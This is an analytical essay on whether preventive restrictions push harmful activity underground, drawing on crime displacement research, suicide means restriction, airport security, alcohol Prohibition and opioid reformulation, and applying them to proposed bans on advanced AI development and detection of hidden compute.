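# Whether Preventive Restrictions Push Threats Underground

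## What it means to push a threat underground, and how hidden activity is measured

A preventive restriction is a rule that limits an activity before it does harm, instead of punishing the harm afterwards. Examples include bans on drugs and germ weapons, and export controls, which require a licence to send listed goods, software or knowledge abroad. Critics have long objected that such rules push the activity underground instead of ending it, so that the authorities have more trouble seeing and stopping it.

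Critics of drug policy call this the balloon effect, because squeezing a balloon in one place makes it bulge in another. A London School of Economics policy brief (LSE, 2022) uses the image for the side effects of drug control in general. Its evidence that the usual approach has failed includes a 22% rise in reported drug users between 2010 and 2019.

People now make the same objection to limits on AI. The essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, written when GPT-4 was the standard for a strong model, predicts that a halt to AI research would produce illegal labs inside the countries that adopt it. These labs would use hardware abroad to evade detection, and would "presumably" care much less about safety than legal ones. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* predicts that hostile states and criminal groups would also carry on in secret. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative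 Greg Casar announced a proposed ban on superintelligence in the US Congress on 3 September 2026 (Marcus, 2026, *The new Sanders-Casar Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*).

### Three claims in one

The prediction about illegal labs combines three claims. The first is that people who would have trained a model in a legal lab will train it somewhere else. The second is that the activity that moves becomes harder to see. The third is that the world ends up worse off than it would have been without the restriction.

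Some people accept one of these claims without the others. Marcus opposes the Sanders-Casar bill partly because he thinks a permanent ban by one country would leave the United States behind. He assumes that work would continue abroad, but not that it would be secret. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want a ban on research into more powerful AI, concede in *Why a research ban*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, that some people might start an underground network for sharing results. They accept that some work might move and some might become secret, but deny that the ban would therefore do more harm than good.

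### Displacement and its opposite

Criminologists have studied movement the most. They call it displacement when a restriction shifts activity to another place, time, method, target, product or supplier instead of ending it. The reverse, called diffusion of benefits, occurs when harm also falls in places or forms that the restriction did not cover, often because offenders do not know how far it extends. *Popping the Balloon Effect* (Windle and Farrell, 2012) pairs ten types of displacement in the drug trade with ten matching types of diffusion. Six of these pairs are the most relevant here.

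| What changes | Displacement | Diffusion of benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Place | Traffickers avoid a new checkpoint by taking other roads | Trafficking falls on the other roads too |
| Time | A street market changes its hours | Dealing also falls at hours when no police patrol |
| Method | Smugglers hide the drugs differently | Smugglers give up other hiding places once police discover one |
| Target | Couriers try a different but similar airport | Couriers avoid similar airports as well |
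| Product | Dealers switch to another drug | Dealers cut back on other drugs too |
| Supplier | New couriers and farmers replace the arrested ones | The arrests deter other couriers and farmers |

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* would exclude the last row, because it counts only changes made by the same offenders and calls the arrival of new ones replacement. The distinction matters little for judging a ban, since the harm continues either way. Higher prices often attract the new suppliers. When Turkey effectively halted illicit opium production in the 1970s, the shortage may have raised prices enough for farmers in other countries, with no connection to the Turkish ones, to start growing opium poppies.

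Displacement does not necessarily cancel the gain from prevention. If a police operation prevents 100 crimes in one district and causes 50 more in the next, there are still 50 fewer overall. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's summary, researchers evaluating crime prevention find displacement in about 26% of the instances where they look for it and diffusion in 27%. Neither typology, however, has a category for visibility. Moving contraband to a better hiding place and moving it to one that is merely different both count as a change of method, though only the better hiding place makes smuggling harder to police.

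### When a restriction backfires

The detection rate is the share of an illegal activity that authorities, journalists or researchers find. The same measure works for legal activity, as the share that outsiders can see. Suppose that a restriction has the following effect, in arbitrary units:

| | Seen | Unseen | Total | Detection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 90 | 10 | 100 | 90% |
| After | 12 | 28 | 40 | 30% |

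Total activity falls by 60 units, with seen activity down 87% and unseen activity up 180%. An official who counted only the seen units and a critic who somehow knew the unseen ones would report opposite trends, and both reports would be accurate for the activity they covered.

Whether the restriction has backfired depends on how much worse an unseen unit is than a seen one. Let a seen unit do 1 unit of harm and an unseen unit do *k*. Harm before the restriction is 90 + 10*k*, and harm afterwards is 12 + 28*k*. The restriction makes things worse only if

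90 + 10*k* < 12 + 28*k*, which means 78 < 18*k*, or *k* > 4.3.

In general, the break-even value of *k* is the fall in seen activity divided by the rise in unseen activity. If unseen activity does not rise, a restriction that cuts seen activity cannot backfire by this measure, whatever the value of *k*. A falling detection rate therefore does not prove the critic's case. If 3 units were seen and 7 unseen after the restriction, the detection rate would also be 30%, but there would be less hidden activity than before.

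*k* depends mostly on how much harm someone can prevent by seeing the activity in time. If authorities avert a share *p* of the harm from whatever they see, and hidden work is otherwise no more dangerous than open work, then *k* = 1/(1 − *p*). For *k* to exceed 4.3, *p* must be above about 77%. If hidden work is also twice as dangerous in itself, because nobody enforces safety rules there, a *p* of 54% is enough.

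For street drugs *p* is probably low, because the harm comes in many small amounts and arresting a dealer prevents little of it if another dealer takes over. A secret weapons programme, by contrast, may do no harm for years and then all of it at once, so inspectors who find the factory in time prevent nearly all the harm. Here *k* could be 10 or 100. Dangerous AI models may belong in this class. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that containing a catastrophically dangerous model, once it exists, would mean extending restrictions to any hardware that could run it, which is much harder than restricting training. Discovering such a project only after training has finished therefore means missing the easier chance to stop it.

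Seeing an activity prevents harm only if the observer can do something about it, which favours restrictions. Before a ban, the 90 seen units may be entirely legal, and then *p* may be close to zero however clearly they are seen. A ban also gives the authorities power over what they still see. If they shut down all 12 seen units in the example, the break-even value of *k* rises from 4.3 to 5. Even without a ban, open activity is not fully visible. Bello (2026) points out in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI* that the most capable AI models are often unreleased, so outsiders have trouble seeing them.

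### Why the usual counts mislead

In real cases nobody has the "unseen" column. The records cover only seizures, arrests and discoveries. Each count is the amount of activity multiplied by the share that someone caught, and both are unknown. Portugal, for example, stopped prosecuting people for possessing small amounts of drugs in 2001. UNODC's *Confronting unintended consequences* (2009), a chapter of the United Nations drugs office's World Drug Report, reports that Portuguese cocaine seizures then rose sevenfold by 2006, while cocaine use apparently doubled from a low base. The rise in seizures could mean that far more cocaine was passing through on its way to other countries, or that customs officers got better or luckier at finding it. The chapter also warns that police give little thought to what arrests and seizures achieve when these are the main measure of their performance.

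Caught offenders are also a poor sample. Windle and Farrell reject the most pessimistic version of the balloon effect, in which police arrest only the inept traffickers and strengthen the trade by leaving the market to the skilled ones. They argue that some groups fold under pressure and others continue at a lower level. Those that reorganise pay for new routes, contacts and security, which they would already have adopted if these were cheap. This is a fair answer to the claim that enforcement makes traffickers stronger, but it does not solve the sampling problem. A researcher who relies on court files learns mostly about smugglers who got caught, and is likely to overestimate the detection rate.

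Deterrence produces the opposite error, because a government that considers a nuclear weapons programme and drops the idea may leave nothing to count. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, argues that this has hidden most of what American sanctions achieved. Since the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat credible, states that depended on the United States have mostly not started programmes. The states that did start them were insulated, inward-looking regimes with little to lose, and sanctions against them usually failed, so a count of imposed sanctions alone shows mostly failures. Miller supports this with statistics on countries from 1950 to 2000 and with the histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes. Fearon (2002) derives a similar result for military crises: because states choose which disputes to enter, threats issued after a challenge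 tend to fail in just the cases where they are most credible.

Measurements of hidden activity miss both the projects that restrictions deterred, which makes restrictions look worse than they are, and the projects that nobody discovered, which makes them look better. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

Nobody can observe what would have happened without the restriction. Windle and Farrell propose that without drug enforcement, cheaper transport, freer borders and better crop yields would have made the drug trade grow much faster. They admit that the size of the trade without enforcement cannot be known. This weakens the LSE brief's argument that rising drug use shows the policy has failed, but it also weakens their own hypothesis, since containment "to an unknown extent" is compatible with almost any trend.

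No one can observe how many people would use a banned drug if it were legal, so the best available substitute is a comparison with a legal drug. UNODC uses tobacco. In Bolivia, which produced about a tenth of the world's cocaine, 27% of adults smoked cigarettes every day and about 0.8% used cocaine in a given year. The contrast suggests that prohibition prevents a great deal of use, but it cannot show how much, because cocaine and cigarettes differ in more than their legal status. Legal sale does not eliminate the hidden market either. According to the same UNODC chapter, smokers consume 10% or more of the world's tobacco untaxed.

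### Estimating the hidden total

Researchers look for traces that hidden activity leaves in other records, such as prices. If a restriction cuts the supply of a drug while demand holds steady, its price should rise. But the price also rises when demand grows, and sellers charge more for taking greater risks even if they sell nearly as much as before. Dealers who run short may also dilute the drug instead of charging more, so analysts calculate the price of a pure gram. Their samples come largely from seizures and undercover purchases, so the results still depend on who gets caught. Death counts don't depend on police activity, but they do depend on the drug's strength and on medical care, so deaths can rise while use falls.

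Analysts compare one country's recorded exports with its trading partner's recorded imports. A gap may indicate smuggling, though freight costs, clerical errors and goods that pass through third countries also create gaps.

A related method starts from total production and subtracts everything with a known owner. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) applies it to AI chips, using data from the research group Epoch AI. Of 20.2 million advanced chips, Epoch had traced 15.7 million to the companies that owned them and had identified the buildings that housed 15%. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace much of the remaining 4.5 million, leaving something like a million unaccounted for. That figure is a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, not an estimate of its size, because a chip without a known owner may sit in an ordinary company's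 server room.

Physical signs such as heat and electricity use provide another check, but they become less reliable as facilities shrink. Koopmanschap and Barten cite a satellite-image classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four below that size. Detection also gets harder as chips become more efficient. In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2025) estimate that 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draw about 130 megawatts and that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 a year. If that pace held for five years, the same computing power would need only about 12 megawatts.

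Defectors, whistleblowers and spies can report things that instruments can't detect, including a project's purpose. Scher and Thiergart say that such sources can add confidence that no secret AI work is under way. This modest claim is probably right, since an insider may know only one part of a project or have reasons to exaggerate, and the lack of a defector proves little. Researchers can fill gaps with simulations, which use the costs, delays and detection risks of known cases to model many hypothetical ones. However, the known cases are only those that were discovered, and they may differ from those that stayed hidden.

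When two groups search independently, the overlap between their lists can be used to estimate the total. Ecologists use this method, called capture-recapture, to count animals. Suppose that after the restriction in the example, customs officers find 8 units and journalists find 5, with 1 unit on both lists. The officers have found one in five of the journalists' cases, so they have presumably found about one in five of all cases, which gives an estimated total of 8 × 5 / 1 = 40. Together the two groups have seen 12 units, which leaves 28 unseen, as in the table. If 2 units had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 20, with 11 seen and 9 unseen. That is less hidden activity than before the restriction, so the restriction would not have backfired at any value of *k*. With numbers this small, a single case can change the conclusion. Careless operators are also more likely to appear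 on both lists, which makes the estimate of hidden activity too low.

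## How often closing one route moves the harm elsewhere

Researchers have looked for displacement most often in ordinary crime. Much of their evidence concerns situational crime prevention, which uses measures such as better locks or identity checks to make a particular offence harder or riskier, without trying to change the people who commit it. In *Assessing the extent of crime displacement and diffusion of benefits*, Guerette and Bowers (2009) searched more than 200 evaluations of such measures and found 102 that gave some information about side effects. These contained 574 separate tests. Two reviewers independently recorded whether the evidence in each test was consistent with displacement or with its opposite, diffusion of benefits (Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, *Appendix A*).

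In their review, Guerette and Bowers found displacement in 26% of tests and diffusion in 27%. Each test counts equally in these rates, whether one burglary in fifty moved or all of them did. They could compare the amount of crime that moved elsewhere with the amount prevented in only 13 studies. Where some crime did move, it was usually less than the amount prevented.

The overall rates also hide a difference between types of displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement* breaks down 572 of the tests:

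| What might change | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Type of offence | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | 49 | 22% | 12% |
| Time | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Nearly half the tests measured whether crime moved to another location. In the other 300, displacement turned up 28% of the time and diffusion only 17%, so the reassuring result that the two are equally common depends on the location tests. Only 49 tests covered changes of method, which come closest to what people mean by going underground. Many of the evaluations also had weak designs, and the Center warns that offenders may switch to crimes that are harder to detect, such as internet fraud. The true rate of displacement could be higher than 26%.

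### Police patrols at crime hot spots

Studies of policing have better designs. Braga, Turchan and colleagues (2019), in *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime*, reviewed 65 studies of extra policing in small places with a lot of crime, 27 of them randomised experiments. On average crime fell slightly, by 0.13 standard deviations (0.11 in the randomised experiments). Of the 40 tests that also measured crime in the surrounding area, 29 leaned towards diffusion, meaning that the surrounding area benefited too, and 11 towards displacement. The only statistically significant displacement came from foot patrols in Philadelphia, which cut violent street crime by 23% where the officers walked and pushed a smaller amount into nearby streets.

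Most of these researchers looked for displaced crime only a block or two away. Even if every crime moved, some would land outside the study area or scatter too thinly to notice, as Braga and colleagues acknowledge.

An experiment in Bogotá, which their review includes, was large enough to reduce this problem. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, worked with the city to randomly assign 1,919 streets to eight months of doubled police patrols, better municipal services, both or neither. Crime fell modestly on the treated streets but moved to neighbouring ones, especially property crime, and the researchers could rule out a total reduction in crime of more than 2%. A working-paper version reports suggestive evidence that homicides and rapes fell by 5% across the city. Blattman and colleagues suggest that crimes with a sustained motive move, while a police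 presence may permanently prevent crimes of passion.

Braga and colleagues object that treated and untreated streets were adjacent, so the patrols probably affected both. Blattman and colleagues designed their statistical tests to handle such spillovers, so their result deserves more weight than one study among 65 usually would. It doesn't overturn the other findings, but it makes it less certain that displacement is rare for property crime in a dense city.

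### Domestic gas and pesticides

Suicide is an unusually good test of displacement because deaths are easier to count than burglaries, and a country's death records cover every method and district. Until the 1960s, British homes used coal gas, which contained poisonous carbon monoxide. Suppliers then switched to less toxic gas and finally to natural gas, for economic reasons. Clarke and Mayhew (1988), in *British Gas Suicide Story and Its Criminological Implications*, tracked suicides in England and Wales over this period. The last column subtracts gas suicides from the total.

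| Year | All suicides | By domestic gas | By other methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1963 | 5,714 | 2,368 | 3,346 |
| 1964 | 5,566 | 2,088 | 3,478 |
| 1966 | 4,994 | 1,593 | 3,401 |
| 1968 | 4,584 | 988 | 3,596 |
| 1970 | 3,940 | 511 | 3,429 |
| 1972 | 3,770 | 197 | 3,573 |
| 1974 | 3,899 | 50 | 3,849 |
| 1975 | 3,693 | 23 | 3,670 |

Between 1963 and 1975, yearly gas suicides fell by 2,345, while suicides by other methods rose by 324. Even if all 324 people would otherwise have used gas, only about 14% of the deaths moved to another method. With 1974 as the end year, the figure is 22%. Both figures assume that suicides by other methods would have stayed level if the gas had remained poisonous. Suicide was increasing in most of Europe at the time, so suicides by other methods might have risen anyway, in which case fewer deaths moved than these figures suggest.

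Kreitman (1976), in *The coal gas story*, found that gas suicides fell in every age group and both sexes as the carbon monoxide content fell, in Scotland as well as in England and Wales, so a change in one part of the population is unlikely to explain the trend. But the effect on total suicides seemed weaker in Scotland and the Netherlands. Clarke and Mayhew, in *Crime as Opportunity*, conclude that other forms of suicide happened to rise there at the same time and masked the benefit. They may be right, but the totals would look the same if people had switched to other methods. The English figures are stronger evidence because they don't need this explanation.

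Sri Lanka's suicide rate peaked at 47 per 100,000 people in 1995, when the government finished banning the most toxic class of pesticides, and had halved by 2005, according to *The impact of pesticide regulations on suicide in Sri Lanka* (Gunnell, Fernando and colleagues, 2007). Some of the harm shifted to other pesticides at first. *Influence of pesticide regulation on acute poisoning deaths in Sri Lanka* (Roberts, Karunarathna and colleagues, 2003) found that deaths from one substitute rose from 1 in 1994 to 50 in 1998. The government banned that pesticide too, and three years later deaths from it had fallen to 3.

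After another round of bans between 2008 and 2011, pesticide suicides fell from 8.5 to 4.2 per 100,000 between 2011 and 2015, while suicides by all other means rose from 9.9 to 10.1 (Knipe, Chang and colleagues, 2017, *Suicide prevention through means restriction*). Other methods therefore offset at most about 5% of the reduction. The deaths from the substitute in the 1990s show that people readily replaced one pesticide with another, but the bans worked because the remaining products were less likely to kill.

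### Metal detectors at airports

Hijackers responded differently from people in crisis. Airports in the United States and elsewhere began installing metal detectors in January 1973, and hijackings dropped sharply. *The Effectiveness of Antiterrorism Policies* (Enders and Sandler, 1993) examined quarterly counts of international terrorist attacks from 1968 to 1988. Its model estimated the number of attacks of each type from earlier numbers of every type, with an extra term for the change when a policy began. The paper found that metal detectors reduced hijackings but increased kidnappings, assassinations and incidents in which attackers seized a building and held hostages. Fortifying embassies reduced hostage seizures but, in the long run, increased assassinations.

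The new attacks could be more harmful than the old ones. *The Trade-Offs of Counterterrorism Policies* (Bandyopadhyay and Sandler, 2023) reports that kidnappings in the 1970s caused more casualties than hijackings. Within a few years, hijackers also got past the detectors with plastic guns or bottles of supposedly flammable liquid.

CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that rates crime policies, summarises a 2006 review by Lum, Kennedy and Sherley that pooled five studies of airport security. There were about 6 fewer hijackings and 7 more attacks of other kinds per observation period, and the combined change was not statistically significant. The agreement between the five studies is weaker evidence than it seems, because four of them used data from the same two decades.

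Dugan, LaFree and Piquero (2005), in *Testing a Rational Choice Model of Airline Hijackings*, modelled the time between hijacking attempts, using 828 attempts from before 1986. They separated terrorists from hijackers with other motives, many of whom wanted to get to Cuba. Metal detectors and police at checkpoints reduced attempts overall. But the policies they studied significantly reduced hijackings only by non-terrorists, not by terrorists.

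If some hijackers switched to kidnapping, it is unclear which ones did. The database behind the hijacking chart in Bandyopadhyay and Sandler's article counts a domestic American flight diverted to Cuba as international terrorism if the purpose was political, including asylum. An asylum seeker stopped by a metal detector had little reason to kidnap a diplomat instead. Some of the fall in hijackings and some of the rise in kidnappings may therefore have involved different people, in which case the two trends overstate displacement. Some displacement probably did occur, because Enders and Sandler found the same pattern at embassies, where asylum seekers cannot explain it.

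Hijacking also encouraged imitation. Dugan and colleagues cite Holden's earlier estimate that each successful hijacking for ransom in the United States led to two more attempts on average. Preventing one could therefore prevent others, a benefit that comparing hijackers' alternatives would leave out.

### Why some harm moves and some does not

People with a weak motive tend to stop when a restriction makes the activity harder. After police closed streets and patrolled a prostitution area in London, many of the women gave up the trade instead of moving, because it was no longer an easy way to make money, according to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing. Career criminals and people with addictions are more likely to look for another opportunity. This fits the result from Bogotá, where theft moved more than violence, since theft pays equally well on the next street.

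Even a highly motivated offender needs an alternative that serves the same purpose. A terrorist group can replace hijacking with kidnapping because both can bring ransom, the release of prisoners and publicity, but kidnapping doesn't help a hijacker who wants to fly to Cuba. Offenders must also know about the alternative and have the skills to use it, which is why crime that does move tends to move to nearby places and similar targets. Tighter security at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s reduced robberies there without any sign of a shift to bank robbery, which is a very different crime.

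Planning gives people time to adapt to a restriction. Suicidal crises often pass, so removing the method closest to hand can save a life even though others exist. Someone who has planned for months can wait, learn a new technique or recruit a person who already knows it, so displacement by planners may appear late. A researcher who stopped counting hijackings in 1976 would have missed the wave that Bandyopadhyay and Sandler date to 1978–1981, after hijackers had adapted. Many of the policing experiments lasted less than a year and could have missed similar delayed effects.

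Suppose a restriction stops the 95 offenders in 100 who act casually, while the 5 who plan ahead switch to another route. For shoplifting, this is a great success. But if those 5 would have done nearly all the harm, as might be true of people trying to build a weapon, the restriction has achieved little.

### From burglars to states

These numbers do not carry over to governments and organised networks, which have money, specialists and years to spend, and are not expected to abandon a weapons programme because a mood has passed. The 26% rate comes from tests of locks and street lighting and does not predict what a state that wants a bomb will do. The British gas figures are also a poor guide to how many determined buyers will give up.

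Organised actors do not always find another way. After September 2001 the United States made targets at home harder to attack. Hsu, Vásquez and McDowall (2018), in *A Time-Series Analysis of Terrorism*, found no support for the idea that this sent terrorists after American targets abroad. Simon Perry led a study of Israel's security barrier that found fewer suicide bombings and other attacks, with little apparent displacement, although in some places terrorists turned to opportunistic attacks that needed less planning. War and police action were also changing in both cases, so the security measures may not fully explain these results.

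Planning can make a restriction more effective. A careful actor may decide in advance that the restriction makes a project no longer worth pursuing. Miller found this among states that depended on the United States, most of which never started nuclear programmes. Complex projects also have more points of failure. A burglar needs only another unlocked house, whereas an organisation may need a rare material, a supplier and several experts at once, and may be unable to replace one of them. Wealth and patience make displacement more likely only if the actor can buy or build a substitute.

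These studies test whether a restriction moves harm elsewhere, but they provide little evidence about whether it hides the harm, because the harm that moved was usually about as visible as before. Coroners record a death whatever the method, and kidnappers who want ransom or publicity have to make themselves known. People making illegal drugs or weapons, by contrast, have a strong incentive to choose the substitute that is hardest to detect.

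## Alcohol, opioids and the claim that bans make drugs stronger

Making a drug stronger lets smugglers fit the same number of doses into a smaller package, which is harder to find. Richard Cowan, who later ran the marijuana-reform group NORML, turned this into a general rule in a 1986 essay on crack cocaine. Undark's *How Iron-Clad Is the Iron Law of Prohibition?* (2023) quotes his "iron law": "the more intense the law enforcement, the more potent the drugs will become". The economist Mark Thornton applied it to alcohol in a 1991 paper for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank.

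In 2017 the public health experts Leo Beletsky and Corey Davis applied the rule to opioids. They argued that crackdowns had moved American users from prescription painkillers to heroin and then to fentanyl, a synthetic opioid up to 50 times as strong as heroin. If the rule holds, stricter enforcement makes each illegal dose more harmful and the ban more likely to backfire.

### The price argument

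Suppose a weak package of a drug costs $2 to make and a strong one costs $4. In a legal market, the strong package sells for twice as much, and many buyers choose the weak one. A ban forces sellers to hide both. If hiding a package costs $6 regardless of its strength, the prices become $8 and $10. The strong package now costs only 1.25 times as much as the weak one, so buyers shift towards it.

| Hiding cost per package | Weak package | Strong package | Price ratio |
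|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 4 | 2.00 |
| 6 | 8 | 10 | 1.25 |
| 18 | 20 | 22 | 1.10 |

Economists call this the Alchian-Allen effect, and an article from AIER, a free-market research institute, uses it to explain the rise in opioid deaths. The effect looks larger when prices are compared per dose. If the strong package holds twice as much of the drug, a dose costs 2 in either form before the ban. A hiding cost of 6 per package raises that to 8 in weak form and 5 in strong form. Even the strong form then costs two and a half times as much as before, so the same argument implies that people will take less of the drug overall.

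It also assumes that the cost of hiding depends on bulk. If courts set sentences by the amount of pure drug, hiding the strong package might cost 12 instead of 6. The prices would then be 8 and 16, still a ratio of 2, so buyers would have no new reason to switch.

### Beer and spirits under Prohibition

The United States outlawed the production and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. According to price figures that Thornton takes from Irving Fisher, an economist who supported the ban, beer went up by more than 700%, brandy by 433% and spirits by only 270%. The price of spirits relative to beer therefore fell by more than half, as expected under the price argument. Whisky is roughly eight times as strong as beer, according to Scientific American, so a bootlegger could hide the same amount of alcohol in far less space.

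Nobody kept sales records for illegal drink. Miron and Zwiebel, in *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), estimated consumption from statistics on deaths, mental illness and crime. Drinking fell at first to about 30% of its earlier level, then recovered within several years to 60–70%. Another Cato Institute article, on fentanyl, says that spirits and fortified wine rose from 40% of alcohol consumption to almost 90%. Combining the two gives a rough picture, with total consumption before the ban set at 100 units of alcohol:

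| | Before Prohibition | Late Prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Spirits and fortified wine | 40 | 58 |
| Beer and ordinary wine | 60 | 7 |
| Total | 100 | 65 |

People drank about 53 fewer units in weak forms and 18 more in strong ones, so about a third of the drop in weaker drinks was displacement and the rest was a real fall in drinking. The exact numbers are unreliable because they come from different sources, but Thornton also reports that people drank more spirits than before the ban. That cannot have been true in the first years, when total drinking fell to 30 units, less than people had drunk in spirits alone before the ban. The displacement built up later, as bootleggers improved their methods and expanded.

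Each kind of drink also got stronger. Thornton puts typical strength during Prohibition at 150% or more of the level before or after, which is at least 50% higher. Undark misreports this as an increase of 150%. Deaths from poisoned liquor rose from 1,064 in 1920 to 4,154 in 1925. The trade's move underground was only partly to blame, because the government required manufacturers to put dangerous additives in industrial alcohol, and some of that alcohol ended up in bootleg drink.

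The authorities also lost control of where people drank. Before the ban, towns had used licences and local rules to keep saloons away from schools and churches. Speakeasies, the hidden bars that replaced the saloons, opened wherever their owners liked. One historian counted twice as many speakeasies in Rochester, New York, as saloons that had closed. But some of the displaced drinking remained visible to regulators. Sales of alcoholic liquor by doctors and hospitals doubled between 1923 and 1931.

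It is less certain how much of the fall in drinking the ban caused. Deaths from alcoholism and cirrhosis, a liver disease common among heavy drinkers, had dropped during the First World War, before enforcement began. They also dropped in Denmark, Ireland and Britain, which had no such ban. Miron (1999), in *The Effect of Alcohol Prohibition on Alcohol Consumption*, concluded that Prohibition had only a modest effect on drinking and may have increased it. *Did Prohibition Really Work?* argues instead that the ban kept consumption down long after repeal.

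Miron and Zwiebel found that Americans drank about as much just after repeal as in the last years of the ban. Both sides can use this finding, since either the ban was no longer reducing drinking by then or it had changed people's habits. The Depression makes the two explanations even harder to separate because it left people with less money for drink.

The evidence for the shift to spirits is better, because spirits became cheaper relative to beer during Prohibition and people went back to beer and wine after repeal.

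### Stronger cannabis without a ban

Cannabis is the critics' favourite counterexample. *New Drugs, Old Misery* (Caulkins and Humphreys, 2023) reports that cannabis seized by American police before 2000 averaged no more than 5% THC, the main intoxicating ingredient. A few years after legalisation, licensed shops were selling cannabis flower labelled at over 20% on average and extracts close to 70%. Humphreys, a Stanford professor of psychiatry, adds that wine and cigarettes have changed in similar ways while legal, because stronger products make more money. He told Undark that the iron law is an "opinion with no empirical foundation".

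The cannabis figures skip more than a decade, so they don't show how much of the increase came before legalisation. But they do show that bans aren't the only thing that makes drugs stronger. The price argument could still be right, since it concerns one pressure among several. Legal growers no longer have to hide their crop, but they can invest in better plants and extraction equipment, and they compete for customers who want a stronger effect. Beletsky has said that the rule is "not an ironclad law". Peter Reuter, a drug policy researcher at the University of Maryland, dislikes the name and finds the rule too simple, but thinks it describes something that generally happens.

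### OxyContin and heroin

The most careful studies of opioids examine a restriction that a drug company placed on its own product. OxyContin is a painkiller that releases the opioid oxycodone over 12 hours, but people who crushed the pill could get the whole dose at once. In August 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, began shipping only a new version that turned gummy when crushed. In a national survey, misuse of OxyContin fell by about 40% over the next four years. Over the same period, heroin deaths more than tripled, from 1.0 to 3.4 per 100,000 people.

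If the new pill caused the increase in heroin deaths, they should have risen most in the states where misuse of the old pill had been most common. *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes* (Alpert, Powell and Pacula, 2018) tested this. Before the change, the yearly misuse rate ranged from 0.26% in Illinois to 1.15% in Rhode Island and had almost no correlation with heroin deaths. Afterwards, heroin deaths rose more in the high-misuse states. Each percentage-point drop in misuse caused by the new pill led to 3.1 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people. At that rate, the new pill would account for up to 80% of the national increase in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013.

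Other policies changed at about the same time, including a crackdown on Florida clinics that handed out opioids freely, but the result held when Alpert and colleagues left Florida out. Misuse of OxyContin predicted the rise in heroin deaths, while misuse of painkillers in general did not, which is further evidence that the change to OxyContin caused the rise.

In *How the Reformulation of OxyContin Ignited the Heroin Epidemic*, Evans, Lieber and Power (2018) tested every month from 2009 to 2011 for a change in trend and picked the month where the change was clearest. That month was August 2010 for oxycodone prescriptions and September 2010 for heroin deaths. None of the seven other opioids that the US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) tracks showed a significant downward break in that quarter. Some researchers object that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues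 also see a slight increase in heroin deaths from 2007, but it cannot explain why the trend changed so abruptly when OxyContin was reformulated.

Neither team found that the new pill saved lives overall. Evans and colleagues write that a heroin death replaced each opioid death the pill prevented, but that claim is stronger than their statistics allow, because they could not rule out either one-for-one replacement or a small net reduction in deaths. In three of their four groups of states, combined deaths from heroin and other opioids grew more slowly after the change. In the fourth group, which had both heavy oxycodone use and an established heroin market, they grew slightly faster. As with burglars and hijackers, displacement depended on whether a suitable alternative was available.

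The results were worse over a longer period. Powell and Pacula (2020), in *The Evolving Consequences of Oxycontin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses*, found that the states with the most OxyContin misuse later had larger increases in deaths from fentanyl and cocaine as well. Once users moved to illegal dealers, they were exposed to whatever the dealers sold next, and the overall overdose rate rose.

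Some benefits may also take years to appear. Fewer prescriptions mean fewer new users, and *Why have overdose deaths decreased?* reports that the number of Americans with an opioid use disorder fell from 2.1 million in 2016 to 1.6 million in 2019. Much more than the reformulation of one pill contributed to that decline, but a comparison of death rates soon after a restriction does not capture the benefit of people never starting to use opioids.

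OxyContin is good evidence that a restriction can push people to a more dangerous drug, but weak evidence for the price argument. Users chose heroin because it was already on sale and had become cheaper, not because it was compact. Its price had dropped from more than $3,000 per pure gram in 1981 to less than $500 in 2012.

The switch also made drug use harder to see. Manufacturers and distributors must report their oxycodone shipments to the DEA, but nobody reports heroin sales. Alpert and colleagues had no state-level figures on heroin use, so they could not tell whether many people had switched or only a few who were very likely to die. Drug treatment admissions suggest that many had switched. For each percentage point of earlier OxyContin misuse, heroin admissions in 2012 were up by about 51 per 100,000 people, compared with 1.7 extra deaths.

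### Why fentanyl replaced heroin

Fentanyl is the best-known modern example of the iron law. *Fentanyl concentrations in unregulated opioids and the blood of drug toxicity decedents*, a study from British Columbia, cites fentanyl's replacement of heroin as a prime case. The drug is so compact that, by one researcher's estimate, all the illegal fentanyl entering the United States in 2016 would fit in ten industrial barrels.

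Jonathan Caulkins, an operations researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, and Humphreys attribute fentanyl's success to its low production cost instead. At the higher levels of the market, a dose is up to 100 times cheaper to produce than a dose of heroin, since fentanyl needs no poppy fields, farm workers or growing season. Caulkins also points out that much of it arrives in the United States as 120-milligram pills containing only about 2 milligrams of the drug. Enough pills for 200,000 doses weigh 24 kilograms, but the fentanyl in them weighs less than half a kilogram. If bulk mattered so much, traffickers would smuggle the pure drug and press the pills after crossing the border.

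This is a good argument that potency is not the traffickers' main concern today, but a weaker one against the claim that the ban helped fentanyl replace heroin in the first place. Some of heroin's extra cost comes from the law, because governments destroy poppy crops and police raid the stocks that traffickers keep in case a harvest fails. Fentanyl is therefore cheaper partly because it is easier to hide. Reuter adds that users showed little initial demand for fentanyl, which suggests that suppliers drove the change.

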